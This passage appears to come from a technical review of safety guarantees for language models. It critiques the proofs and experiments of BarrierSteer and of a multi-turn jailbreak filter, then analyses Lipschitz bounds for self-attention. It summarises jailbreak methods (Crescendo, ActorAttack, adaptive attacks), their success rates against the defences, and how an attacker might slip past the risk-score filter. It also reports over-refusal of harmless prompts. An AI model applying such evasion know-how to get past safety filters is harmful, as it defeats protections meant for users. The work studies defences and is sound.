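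B(h) = −(1/κ) · ln Σₖ exp(−κ·bₖ(h)).

B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so B(h) ≥ 0 implies that every constraint holds. This makes the safe set somewhat smaller. If four barrier functions have the same value, B is lower than that value by ln(4)/κ, which is 0.014 for the default κ = 100.

At token t, the model has just moved from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ. BarrierSteer looks for the displacement u closest to this observed one that satisfies a barrier condition:

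minimise |u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)|² subject to ∇B(hₜ)·u + α·B(hₜ) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. With one constraint it has an explicit solution. If u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ already satisfies the condition, then u = u₀. Otherwise the solution adds just enough of the gradient:

u = u₀ − [(∇B·u₀ + α·B) / |∇B|²] · ∇B, with B and ∇B evaluated at hₜ.

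The steered state is h′ₜ = hₜ₋₁ + u. On the smallest model tested, the calculation took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP, an earlier method that searches for a safe state by gradient descent.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that u satisfies the barrier condition and that, "under the local dynamics", the safe set B ≥ 0 is therefore locally forward invariant. Outside the set, the violation −B falls in one step to at most e^(−α) times its previous value. The theorem assumes that the barrier functions are continuously differentiable, which their architecture ensures. It also assumes that the hidden state's evolution is locally Lipschitz over the one-step neighbourhood and close to the finite-difference model used in the quadratic program.

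That model is dh/dt = u. A control system usually has the form dh/dt = f(h) + g(h)·u, where f describes how the system moves on its own. Tran and colleagues set f to zero and g to the identity. The transformer then enters only through the displacement hₜ − hₜ₋₁, which the method measures after it occurs. The dynamics don't include the transformer's weights or attention layers. A suitable u exists at any state where ∇B is not zero.

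The equation dh/dt = u is a reasonable description of the edit itself, since a program can write any vector into layer 20. For the same reason, keeping the edited state safe doesn't require a model of how the state changes over time. The program could search for a nearby vector with B ≥ 0, check it, and search again if the check fails. BarrierSteer instead makes a single correction, and Tran and colleagues state that the corrected state need not be in the safe set. The equation does not describe what the network does after the edit, which is the harder problem.

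The proof and the algorithm also start the step from different states. The proof moves the state from hₜ at velocity u for one unit of time, whereas the algorithm adds u to hₜ₋₁. Take B(h) = 1 − h and α = 0.1, and suppose the state has moved from 3 to 1.5. The violation is now 0.5, and the condition requires u ≤ −0.05. The observed displacement of −1.5 already satisfies this condition, so the algorithm changes nothing and the violation remains 0.5. According to the theorem, it should have fallen to 0.45 or less. B is linear here, so the discrepancy does not come from a tangent-plane approximation. With a curved B, a step of size 1 also adds the finite-step remainder.

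The algorithm also intervenes only when a barrier function is negative, which means the state has already left the safe set. It therefore never enforces the condition that would slow a safe state as it approaches the boundary.

### Sampling makes the step map jump

The assumption of locally Lipschitz evolution conflicts with how a language model generates text, because the step from hₜ to hₜ₊₁ includes selecting a discrete token. Suppose the state is a single number h, the model outputs word A if h > 0 and word B otherwise, and the next state is 1 after A and −1 after B. The states 0.001 and −0.001 differ by 0.002, but their successors differ by 2, a thousand times as much. This ratio grows without bound as the two states approach zero from opposite sides, so the step map has no finite Lipschitz constant on any interval around zero.

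Tran and colleagues generated text by always taking the highest-scoring token, so their step map can jump in this way wherever two tokens tie for the highest score. Away from ties, small changes to the state do not change the chosen token, and the evolution is smooth. Random sampling does not remove the jumps, because even with the random draw fixed in advance, the next state jumps wherever the selected token changes.

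A proof can avoid the discontinuity by covering every token. For a fixed token v, let F_v(h) be the next state. If each function b(F_v(h)) has Lipschitz constant at most L, so does their minimum over v, because the minimum cannot change faster than the fastest-changing one. But softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, including those that would begin a harmful sentence, so such a proof would need a decoder that removes the dangerous tokens first. Silvestre and colleagues mention an earlier barrier method that filters the next-token distribution outside the network.

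The hidden state of one token at one layer is also not a complete state. Attention makes hₜ₊₁ depend on the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer up to layer 20, so two prompts with the same hₜ can lead to different values of hₜ₊₁ even if the model picks the same next token.

Tran and colleagues reply to the objection about dynamics that they need the approximation only near the current state, to choose the direction of a correction, and do not claim that it describes a whole trajectory. They add that similar local approximations have worked for diffusion models. Their method also re-evaluates the barrier at every token, which stops errors in the dynamics from accumulating unnoticed but reveals a bad step only after it has happened. Their guarantee is conditional on the learned barrier capturing the intended safety property, a condition also stated in the conference abstract,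 *BarrierSteer*. They say in their appendix that the method does not give a worst-case guarantee.

### What the BarrierSteer experiments measured

Tran and colleagues trained barriers for four open-weight models on responses to 320 harmful requests and tested them on 80 others. For both training and testing, they rewrote the requests using nine methods of getting past a model's safety training. A tenth, adaptive attack, used only for testing, optimised its prompts against the defended model. A separate classifier judged whether the final text was harmful. The table gives attack success in percent, first without and then with BarrierSteer, together with the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

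| Model | Nine attacks | Adaptive attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 → 0.00 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 71.86 → 71.87 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 → 0.83 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 64.73 → 63.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 → 1.28 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 46.47 → 46.56 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 → 0.66 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 55.69 → 55.65 |

The reduction is large and consistent against the nine familiar attacks. Against the adaptive attack, it ranges from almost complete on Llama-2-7B to slight on Gemma-2-9B, where the standard deviation between runs was 23 points.

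These figures come from different steering strengths. The main text gives α = 0.01, but the appendix lists the results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama under α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

Stronger steering blocks more attacks but also makes the model less accurate and more likely to refuse harmless prompts. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 12.7% and 2.7%. Over the same range, MMLU fell from 55.7 to 50.2 and 37.8, and the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 29% to 60% and 77%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was about 13% at α = 0.01, roughly half the original 25%. It was no higher at α = 0.001, and several competing interventions caused a similar drop, so steering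 strength alone does not explain the drop.

The experiments recorded harmful text, not the value of B along each trajectory, so they do not test Theorem 1 directly. However, the theorem's contraction rate probably does not explain the results. At α = 0.01, a violation shrinks by 1% per token under the theorem, so halving it would take 69 tokens. With α ten times smaller, halving it would take ten times as long, yet static attack success on Qwen was still 0.2%. A more likely explanation is that the condition cancels the part of the latest displacement that lowered B, which it does for any positive α. The direction of the correction also matters. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same trained barrier to decide when to intervene but applied a fixed change to the state, and attacks still succeeded 18.2% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the change.

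On Gemma, raising α did not weaken the adaptive attack, which succeeded between 53% and 73% of the time for every α from 0.001 to 1. This would happen if the attack produced harmful text while all the barrier functions were positive, because the algorithm would then never intervene and α would have no effect. The learned barrier would then be at fault, not the model of the dynamics. Recording the values of B during successful attacks would show whether this is the cause.

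In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and combined them into a single function B with κ = 0.01. The share of harmful responses fell from 22.77% to 0.86%. With K barriers, B is at most their average value minus ln(K)/κ, so here B ≥ 0 is possible only in states where the barrier functions average at least 264. If no state reaches that average, the set whose invariance the theorem asserts is empty. The controller then has to intervene very strongly once any barrier function is negative, which may be why the rate of harmful responses is so low. With κ = 50, where B is close to the true minimum of the barrier functions, the rate was 7.59%. They report only the rate of harmful responses for this experiment, so any loss of usefulness is unknown.

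### From a safe hidden state to safe text

BarrierSteer labels whole responses. If a response is harmful, training treats all its hidden states as unsafe, from the first token to the last, so a few hundred requests yield about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The barrier therefore learns to recognise states from responses that turned out to be harmful. This may be useful as an early warning, but it predicts what the unmodified model would do, and steering changes the rest of the response.

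A positive barrier value at layer 20 also does not constrain the layers after it. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so twelve more follow the edited one, and they mix the edited state with stored information from earlier tokens. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that these layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text from a state that the barrier accepts. Ruling this out would require a bound on how far the later layers can move a state, which takes a Lipschitz constant of the real transformer. It would also require proof that the barrier is right about every state it accepts, which a finite set of labelled responses cannot provide.

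### Dialogue turns

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, take a whole exchange as one step. Their concern is an attacker who begins with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden topic over several turns. They represent each query by a sentence embedding, a vector of 768 numbers from a small pretrained language model. With uₖ for the embedding of the query at turn k, a learned network G updates a state:

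xₖ = G(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), with x₀ = 0.

A second network is trained to predict the embedding of the model's response from xₖ and uₖ by minimising the mean squared error. A third network gives a risk score s(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) between −1 and 1, equal to the predicted probability of an unsafe response minus that of the most likely safe label. GPT-4o produced the labels by grading every response from 1 to 5, with only 5 counting as unsafe.

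The barrier function takes the worst case over all queries that a user might reasonably ask at turn k:

φₖ(x) = maxᵤ s(x, u) + η,

where η ≥ 0 is a safety threshold. A state is safe if φₖ(x) < 0, so −φₖ plays the part of b. Theorem 4.2 in the paper states that the language model is invariantly safe if two inequalities hold at every turn k:

φₖ(xₖ₋₁) < 0 and maxᵤ φₖ₊₁(G(xₖ₋₁, u)) < 0.

The first inequality means that no query at the current turn gets an unsafe prediction. The second extends this to the next turn, whatever the user asks now.

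Both inequalities concern G and s, whereas the conclusion concerns the responses of a real language model, and the proof in the appendix has no term for the difference. It goes from "the predictor ranks a safe label above the unsafe one" to "the response is safe" in a single line, which amounts to assuming that the predictor is never wrong. The state xₖ also does not depend on the language model's replies, so two models that receive the same queries get the same xₖ even if one refused and the other complied. Hu and colleagues assume that embeddings and states stay consistent when the same queries are run with a different random seed. This simplification lets a filter trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo work with any other model, but the theorem is then about the surrogate.

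The maximum over all reasonable queries is another obstacle, since nobody can enumerate them. A corollary avoids this maximum by assuming that the attacker's query at each turn is the most dangerous one available and also the one that makes the next turn most dangerous. Under this assumption, checking the actual queries is enough. Real attackers may not choose queries this way, and recorded attacks are not evidence that they do.

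In practice, the method is simpler than the theorem because it only computes s for the current query and blocks the query if s + η ≥ 0. Because refusing is always possible, the filter does not require predicting where the conversation could go next, and its safety depends entirely on whether the predictor is correct for the current query.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter with 200 harmful goals, three multi-turn attack methods and at most eight turns per conversation by default. The table shows attack success in percent without and with the filter, and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. η was 0.001 for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B.

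| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 | 0.4 → 2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 → 4.0 | 45.0 → 18.0 | 40.5 → 15.0 | 7.8 → 9.6 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 32.5 → 10.5 | 5.2 → 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 | 25.0 → 13.5 | 3.5 → 7.4 |

The filter helped on every model, including those not used to train it. It also generalised to attacks absent from its training data. A version trained without ActorAttack or Opposite-day conversations reduced ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5%.

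The attacks that still succeed bear directly on the theorem because each is a counterexample to the step from predicted to actual safety. Every query that the model answered in these conversations had passed the filter, so the predictor had ranked a safe label first, but GPT-4o, which had also supplied the training labels, judged the response unsafe. For Crescendo against GPT-4o, this happened on 26% of the test goals.

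Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which drew three candidate queries at each turn and kept the one with the highest risk score. On GPT-3.5-turbo with η = 0, it succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the filter blocks queries with high risk scores. An attacker trying to evade it would look for harmful queries with low scores.

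Applying Theorem 4.2 to real conversations would require defining a true state, for example as an encoding of everything both sides have said. It would also require a bound ε on the distance between the true state and xₖ, and a Lipschitz constant L for the predictor. As in the model-error argument for simplified dynamics, the threshold η would have to exceed L·ε. With L = 1 and η = 0.001, the distance between xₖ and the true state would have to be less than 0.001. The predictor would also have to be correct for every true state.

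A larger η would allow for more error, but even a small increase makes the filter unusable. In one published conversation, the filter blocked a query that scored 0.0002 and passed a replacement that scored −0.0009. On MMLU, where Hu and colleagues counted every blocked question as wrong, GPT-4o scored 87.0% without the filter, 85.1% with η = 0 and 62.7% with η = 0.001. At least 22% of these ordinary exam questions therefore had risk scores within 0.001 of the blocking threshold.

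## Why dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A barrier proof about a real transformer needs a Lipschitz constant for its attention layers. Kim and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that no such constant holds for all inputs to dot-product self-attention, by constructing inputs that make one entry of the Jacobian arbitrarily large.

### The proof for single numbers

Let the n tokens be single numbers, with n ≥ 2, V = 1 and A equal to a number a ≠ 0. The output for token i is then

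fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, where the weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores a·xᵢ·xⱼ.

The proof needs only the rate at which fᵢ changes with its own token xᵢ. If the score for token j changes at rate rⱼ, its softmax weight Pᵢⱼ changes at rate Pᵢⱼ·(rⱼ − r̄), where r̄ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ rⱼ is the weighted average rate. The token xᵢ affects fᵢ in three ways.

- As a query, it changes the score of every token j at rate a·xⱼ. This contributes Σⱼ xⱼ·Pᵢⱼ·(a·xⱼ − a·fᵢ), which equals a·(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ² − fᵢ²).
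- As a key, it changes token i's score for itself at a further rate of a·xᵢ, which contributes a·Pᵢᵢ·xᵢ·(xᵢ − fᵢ).
- As a value, it is one of the numbers being averaged, which contributes Pᵢᵢ.

The bracket in the query term is the variance of the tokens when token j has probability Pᵢⱼ. Writing it as Varᵢ gives

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Varᵢ + a·Pᵢᵢ·xᵢ·(xᵢ − fᵢ) + Pᵢᵢ.

Now set xᵢ = 0. Every score a·xᵢ·xⱼ is zero, so all n weights equal 1/n, whatever the other tokens are. The key term vanishes, and what remains is

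∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Var + 1/n,

where Var is the ordinary variance of the n tokens. Moving the other tokens apart makes this variance arbitrarily large without changing the weights. The norm of a Jacobian is at least the size of any of its entries, so no finite global constant exists. The argument works in every p-norm, including the Euclidean one.

With a = 1 and the tokens (0, s, −s), the variance is 2s²/3, and the entry is 2s²/3 + 1/3. The entry equals 1 at s = 1, 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100.

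At s = 100, the first token gives each token a weight of one third, and its output is 0 because the other two tokens' values cancel. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes the scores from (0, 0, 0) to about (0, 1, −1). The weights become about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the output rises to 57.5, a change 5,750 times as large as the change in the input. If the first token moves to 0.05, the output is 99.3.

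The output changes by an amount proportional to s while the first token moves a distance proportional to 1/s, so the ratio of output change to input change grows like s². The theorem does not depend on small inputs producing large outputs, because the output is an average of the tokens and can't go beyond 100.

### Vectors, several heads and masking

For vectors the same calculation, again with xᵢ = 0, gives the block of the Jacobian that describes how token i's output depends on token i:

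V·(C·A + I/n), where C is the covariance matrix of the tokens and I is the identity.

If the tokens vary only along a unit vector u, with variance σ², then C = σ²uuᵀ, and V·C·A has spectral norm σ²·|Vu|·|Aᵀu|. Unless A or V is zero, some direction u makes Vu and Aᵀu both nonzero, and the norm then grows without bound as σ increases.

Kim and colleagues extend the result to several heads by noting that the layer's output is a linear combination of the heads' outputs. This step holds only if the heads do not cancel. If a layer has two identical heads and its output matrix subtracts one from the other, the layer's output is zero for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 even though no weight matrix is zero. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained model.

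Masked self-attention also has no global Lipschitz constant. The last token still averages over the whole sequence, so its output is the same as without the mask, and the proof applies with i = n.

The zero token simplifies the example but isn't necessary. If A and V are the identity in two dimensions and the tokens are (1, 0), (0, s) and (0, −s), the first token has scores of 1, 0 and 0, so its weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 for every s. The second coordinate of its output changes with the second coordinate of its input at a rate of about 0.42s² + 0.58, which is 43 at s = 10. This growth requires only that tokens be far apart and still share the attention weight, so keeping tokens away from zero would not give attention a global Lipschitz constant.

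### Softmax has a constant of ½

Softmax has a global Lipschitz constant of ½, so it is not the reason self-attention lacks one, even though its exponentials look steep. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves this value for every p-norm, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same value for the Euclidean norm from a finer bound on the singular values.

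The Euclidean case has a short proof that uses the variance again. At weights p, the Jacobian of softmax is diag(p) − ppᵀ. For any vector v,

vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ)²,

which is the variance of the numbers vⱼ under the probabilities pⱼ. The matrix is symmetric and this expression is never negative, so the spectral norm is the largest value it takes when v has length 1. Two coordinates of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and numbers within an interval of width w have variance at most w²/4. The norm is therefore at most ½.

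Two equal scores reach this bound. Both weights are then ½, and raising one score while lowering the other by the same small amount changes each weight by half that amount. The value of ¼ that Xu and colleagues gave in 2022, according to Nair, is therefore too small. With more than two scores, the Euclidean norm approaches ½ without reaching it, as two weights tend to ½ and the rest to zero.

Softmax comes close to the bound on real attention scores. Nair added small random perturbations to the scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B computed on prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical reasoning. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. These ratios are for the softmax step alone, with the scores as its input.

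The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ appears in attention too. If x is the list of all the tokens in the scalar case, the query term is

a·Varᵢ = a·xᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)x.

The matrix in the middle still has norm at most ½, but it is now multiplied on both sides by the token list x, whose norm can be arbitrarily large. One factor of x comes from the scores, which change at rates a·xⱼ when the query changes, and the other comes from the values being averaged. Yudin and colleagues' bound on the Jacobian of the full attention layer is likewise a softmax factor of at most ½ multiplied by the squared norm of the input.

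Limiting only one of the two copies of xⱼ is not enough. Suppose the scores use tanh(xᵢ)·tanh(xⱼ), which lies between −1 and 1, while the values remain xⱼ. At (0, s, −s) the entry becomes (2/3)·s·tanh(s) + 1/3. At s = 100 this is 67 instead of 6,667, but it still grows without limit as s increases. Keeping the original scores and averaging tanh(xⱼ) instead of xⱼ gives the same entry. With both changes, the entry at these inputs never exceeds 1.

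*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the bilinear score, the product of two inputs inside the softmax. The tanh example suggests that this is only half of the explanation, because attention with bounded scores and unbounded values has no global constant either. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) treats queries, keys and values as three separate inputs and bounds them all. With a smaller scaling of the scores, it proves a constant of 1, which holds only when all three inputs have unit norm.

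### Repairs that fail

The proof uses a token whose query is zero. Kim and colleagues show that adding bias terms, so that the query is W_Q xᵢ + b_Q and the key is W_K xⱼ + b_K, does not in general make self-attention globally Lipschitz. The key bias has no effect because it adds the same amount to every score for token i, and softmax depends only on differences between scores. The query bias only changes which token has a zero query. If W_Q has full rank, some token satisfies W_Q xᵢ + b_Q = 0, and its attention is again uniform.

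In the scalar example, a query of xᵢ + 1 moves the critical token from 0 to −1. With the tokens (−1, s, −s), the entry is 2s²/3 + 5/9, slightly larger than before.

A more promising repair is to base the scores on distance. Token j's score for token i becomes −|W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ|², up to scaling, so a token whose key is far from the query gets very little weight. If W_Q and W_K differ, this doesn't remove the dangerous case, in which distant tokens share the attention, because a query can lie halfway between two keys that are far apart.

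For example, let the tokens be single numbers with W_Q = 2 and W_K = 1, and take x₁ = t and x₂ = 3t. The first token's query is 2t, and the two keys are t and 3t. Both keys are at distance t from the query, so each weight is ½ and the output is 2t. The derivative of this output with respect to x₂ is ½ − t². At t = 10, the tokens are 10 and 30 and the output is 20. Raising the second token from 30 to 30.1 increases the squared distance between its key and the first token's query from 100 to 102.01. This lowers the second token's weight from 0.5 to 0.12, and the output drops to 12.4.

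Kim and colleagues prove that attention with a distance score has no global Lipschitz constant for any full-rank W_K that differs from W_Q. Setting W_Q = W_K makes it Lipschitz for sequences of a fixed length, because every token is then at distance zero from its own key, and the weight of a distant token shrinks faster than its squared distance grows. Brau and colleagues write the distance score with separate query and key matrices and call it Lipschitz, which is false unless the two matrices are equal.

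### Numerical checks

Kim and colleagues also looked for the divergence numerically, using the optimiser Adam to adjust the input X of a trained dot-product attention layer to increase the norm of the Jacobian. The norm kept rising, with some oscillation that they attribute to the optimiser's momentum. A similar search on the distance-based layer with equal query and key weights converged. No finite run can show that a quantity is unbounded, so that conclusion depends on the proof. The search does show that an ordinary optimiser finds inputs with large Jacobian norms without any built-in information about zero tokens, although nothing restricted it to vectors that text could produce.

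The second check concerns invertibility. A residual connection computes y = x + c·f(x), where c is a scaling factor. If c·f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, one can recover x from y by starting at x = y and repeatedly replacing x with y − c·f(x). Each repetition multiplies the error by at most that constant.

Kim and colleagues tried this on randomly initialised layers with eight heads and 64 tokens of width 64, setting c to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. To trigger the problem, they set one token to zero and drew the others at random. They measured the largest reconstruction error over 128 inputs. The procedure recovered the distance-based layer's inputs when c was small enough, but not the dot-product layer's. It also failed for dot-product layers with trained weights.

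They conclude that the dot-product layer is not invertible in practice, but acknowledge that a Lipschitz constant below 1 is sufficient, not necessary, for invertibility. At the tokens (0, 10, −10) with c = 0.5, the derivative of c·f₁ with respect to x₁ is 33.5, so each repetition multiplies a small error in x₁ by about −33.5 and the procedure fails. Yet the derivative of x₁ + c·f₁ is 34.5, and the full Jacobian of the residual map is invertible there, so nearby outputs still determine their inputs. The experiment therefore confirms that attention can be too steep for this recovery method, but does not show that the layer loses information.

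### What the theorem does not claim

Theorem 3.1 is consistent with attention being smooth and having a finite Lipschitz constant on every bounded set of sequences of a given length, as Kim and colleagues note. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves a version of this result for closed and bounded domains. It treats a sequence as a probability distribution over its tokens, so it can compare sequences of different lengths. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) restricts its result on attention to bounded domains and sequences of fixed length, and cites Kim and colleagues to explain why the domain must be bounded.

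Self-attention is Lipschitz on some unbounded sets. If every token in a sequence equals x, attention returns V·x at each position, whatever the attention weights. On the set of such sequences, its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of V, even though the tokens can have arbitrarily large norm.

The theorem is also stronger than the observation that known bounds grow with the size of the input. Luo and colleagues give that growth as the reason attention is not globally Lipschitz, but a growing upper bound could just be loose. Kim and colleagues settle the matter by computing an actual derivative and showing that it grows.

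The theorem concerns the worst input, and most inputs behave differently as they are scaled up. For example, when the tokens (0.01, 1, −1) are multiplied by a common factor, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is about 1 at a factor of 1, 42 at a factor of 10, and practically 0 at a factor of 100, because nearly all the attention weight is then on the largest token. The derivative keeps growing only if the first token is exactly 0. Castin and colleagues prove more generally that, for very large tokens and a fixed sequence length, the local Lipschitz constant stops depending on the tokens' size, except on a set of configurations with measure zero.

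That exception doesn't help a barrier guarantee much. The Jacobian is continuous, so at any finite size the inputs where it is large fill a small region around each exceptional configuration. A guarantee for a set of states has to cover every such region in that set.

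## Bounds on bounded inputs, and how close they come to measured sensitivity

The known bounds on the Lipschitz constant of one attention layer over a bounded set depend on the sequence length n, the token length R and the norms of the matrices A and V. In a moderate example, the useful bounds are several thousand. For some matrices they are close to the true constant, but sensitivity on real text grows more slowly with n than worst-case sensitivity does.

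### Where the radius comes from

All the bounds assume that every token entering attention has length at most R. With normalisation, R can be computed from the model's parameters alone. If no learned scale exceeds g in size, R is g√d for RMSNorm and g√d + |β| for LayerNorm, where d is the width and β is the learned shift. For a width of 768 with all scales equal to 1 and no shift, R is 27.7, which matches the mean token length that Castin and colleagues measured in a randomly initialised GPT-2.

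They point out that this also holds when normalisation follows each residual addition, because the previous layer has already normalised the input. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that even without normalisation, the possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded.

Normalised tokens lie on the surface of an ellipsoid inside the ball of radius R, so a bound for the whole ball covers many inputs that never occur. The bound also treats attention as a function of the normalised tokens, so a bound for a whole layer must separately account for the effect of normalisation on small changes in its input.

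### The bound that grows with √n

The score of one token for another is at most S = ‖A‖R² in size. In terms of this largest score, Theorem 3.3 of Castin and colleagues gives the following bound on the Lipschitz constant on the ball, in the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence:

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(S²(4n + 1) + n).

To see where it comes from, let every token xⱼ move by a small vector εⱼ, and write x̄ᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ for the average that token i computes. The output for token i then changes by V times the sum of three terms:

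- the value term, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ εⱼ;
- the key term, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ᵢ)·(Axᵢ · εⱼ);
- the query term, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ᵢ)·(xⱼ · Aεᵢ).

Let mᵢ = √(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ|εⱼ|²), the root-mean-square movement of the tokens, weighted by token i's attention. The value term averages the movements, so its length is at most mᵢ. Points in a ball of radius R have variance at most R², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the key term has length at most S·mᵢ and the query term at most S·|εᵢ|.

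It remains to add up the squared changes of all n outputs. If the total movement has length 1, each mᵢ is at most 1, so the sum of the mᵢ² is at most n. This is the source of the √n. If every token attends to the same token, moving that one token moves all n outputs. The proof finishes with the inequality (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²), which gives

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(S²(n + 1) + n).

The proof therefore gives n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1. Using n + 1 makes the bound about half as large when S is large. The theorem for masked attention, which is proved by the same steps, has n + 1. Meyer and colleagues repeat 4n + 1 for both theorems.

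Yudin and colleagues improve the stated constant with a bound of ‖V‖·√n·(1 + 2S). For long sequences, however, this is larger than what Castin and colleagues' proof gives whenever S exceeds about 0.45. Adding the norms of the three terms directly, without the squaring inequality, does better than either unless the sequence is very short:

‖V‖ · ((1 + S)√n + S).

The estimates for the three terms also give a bound that does not depend on n. Suppose no single token moves by more than 1. Then mᵢ and |εᵢ| are both at most 1, and no output moves by more than ‖V‖(1 + 2S). In the maximum token norm, this bound holds on the ball for sequences of any length, with or without a mask. Multiplying it by √n gives Yudin and colleagues' formula. For a barrier function that depends on a single token, the bound without √n is more useful, provided that the argument limits each token's movement separately.

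The bounds so far cover a single attention head. Castin and colleagues bound a layer with several heads by adding up the heads' Lipschitz constants, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix. A calculation in Yudin and colleagues' appendix can give a smaller total. It shows that the Jacobian of the concatenated head outputs has norm at most the square root of the sum of the squared norms of the heads' Jacobians. For twelve heads with a bound of 1,000 each, this gives 3,464 instead of 12,000, before multiplication by the norm of the joint output matrix.

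### How tight it is in the worst case

Castin and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for V equal to the identity. Let γ be the larger of two numbers, the size of the most negative real eigenvalue of A and one eighth of its largest real eigenvalue. The Lipschitz constant on the ball is then at least

√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2γR²)).

As long as n is at most 1 + e^(2γR²), this is at least √(n − 1)/2.

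The proof constructs a sequence in which all the other tokens attend mostly to one token. For a unit eigenvector u of A with a large positive eigenvalue, it places one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at Ru/2. Each of these n − 1 tokens gives the longer token a higher score than it gives the rest, and when the gap exceeds ln(n − 1), the longer token receives more than half of the weight. Moving the longer token then moves n − 1 outputs by at least half as much. For a negative eigenvalue, the proof places the tokens at Ru and −Ru.

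The condition on n is easy to meet. Castin and colleagues estimated γR² to be of the order of 100 to 1,000 in pretrained BERT, which uses unmasked attention, and GPT-2. Even a value of 100 allows about 10^86 tokens. An eigenvalue never exceeds the spectral norm in magnitude, so S is also at least of this order in the heads with these values.

This lower bound contains √n but no factor of S, but the product S√n in the upper bounds can occur for some matrices. In one example, R = 1, V is the identity, and A rotates the plane by a quarter-turn and stretches it by 100, so S = 100. There are 999 tokens at (1, 0) and one token at about (−0.998, 0.069). For each of the 999, the lone token has a score of 6.9 and the others score 0. Since e^6.9 is about 999, the lone token gets half of the weight. Moving it by t in the second coordinate raises its score by 100t and its weight by 25t. The two positions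 are almost 2 apart, so each of the 999 outputs moves by about 50t. The whole output sequence therefore moves by √999 · 50t, or about 1,580t.

The true constant for this matrix is therefore at least 1,580, while the sum of the three norms gives an upper bound of about 3,300. In masked attention, with the lone token at the start of the sequence, the same vectors still give about 1,300. All the tokens have length 1, so normalisation does not exclude them. In this example A has no real eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue lower bound does not apply.

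### Very long sequences and very large tokens

For a fixed R, the general bound goes to infinity with n. The mean-field approach, which treats the sequence as a probability distribution over tokens, avoids this. From earlier work by Geshkovski and others, Castin and colleagues derive a bound without n:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3S) · e^(2S).

Attention scores lie between −S and S, which limits each token's influence. In a sequence of n tokens, no attention weight can exceed e^(2S)/n, so no token can receive more than e^(2S) of attention in total, however long the sequence is. This limit is enormous for realistic S. At S = 100, the mean-field bound is smaller than the general one only for sequences longer than about 10^173 tokens.

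Castin and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant can still grow exponentially in R². When n is close to e^(2γR²), a sequence made of one token and a large cluster has a local constant of about ½γR²·e^(γR²), or ½γR²·√n. The exponent in this lower bound is at most half the exponent in the upper bound. Inserting the limit on total attention into the sum of the three norms closes the gap. If the most attended token receives total attention c, the local constant is at most ‖V‖((1 + S)√c + S). Since c is at most e^(2S), this is at most ‖V‖((1 + S)e^S + S).

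The mean-field bound stated for masked attention is the same as for unmasked attention, but it is slightly too small. With A = 0 and V equal to the identity, the stated bound is 1 and the layer computes running averages. If the first of two tokens moves by 1, the outputs move by 1 and ½, a combined Euclidean distance of about 1.12, which exceeds the bound. This happens because averages over short prefixes give early tokens extra influence. Hardy's inequality, which limits how much running averages can amplify a sequence, gives a corrected bound of ‖V‖((2 + 4S)e^(2S) + S).

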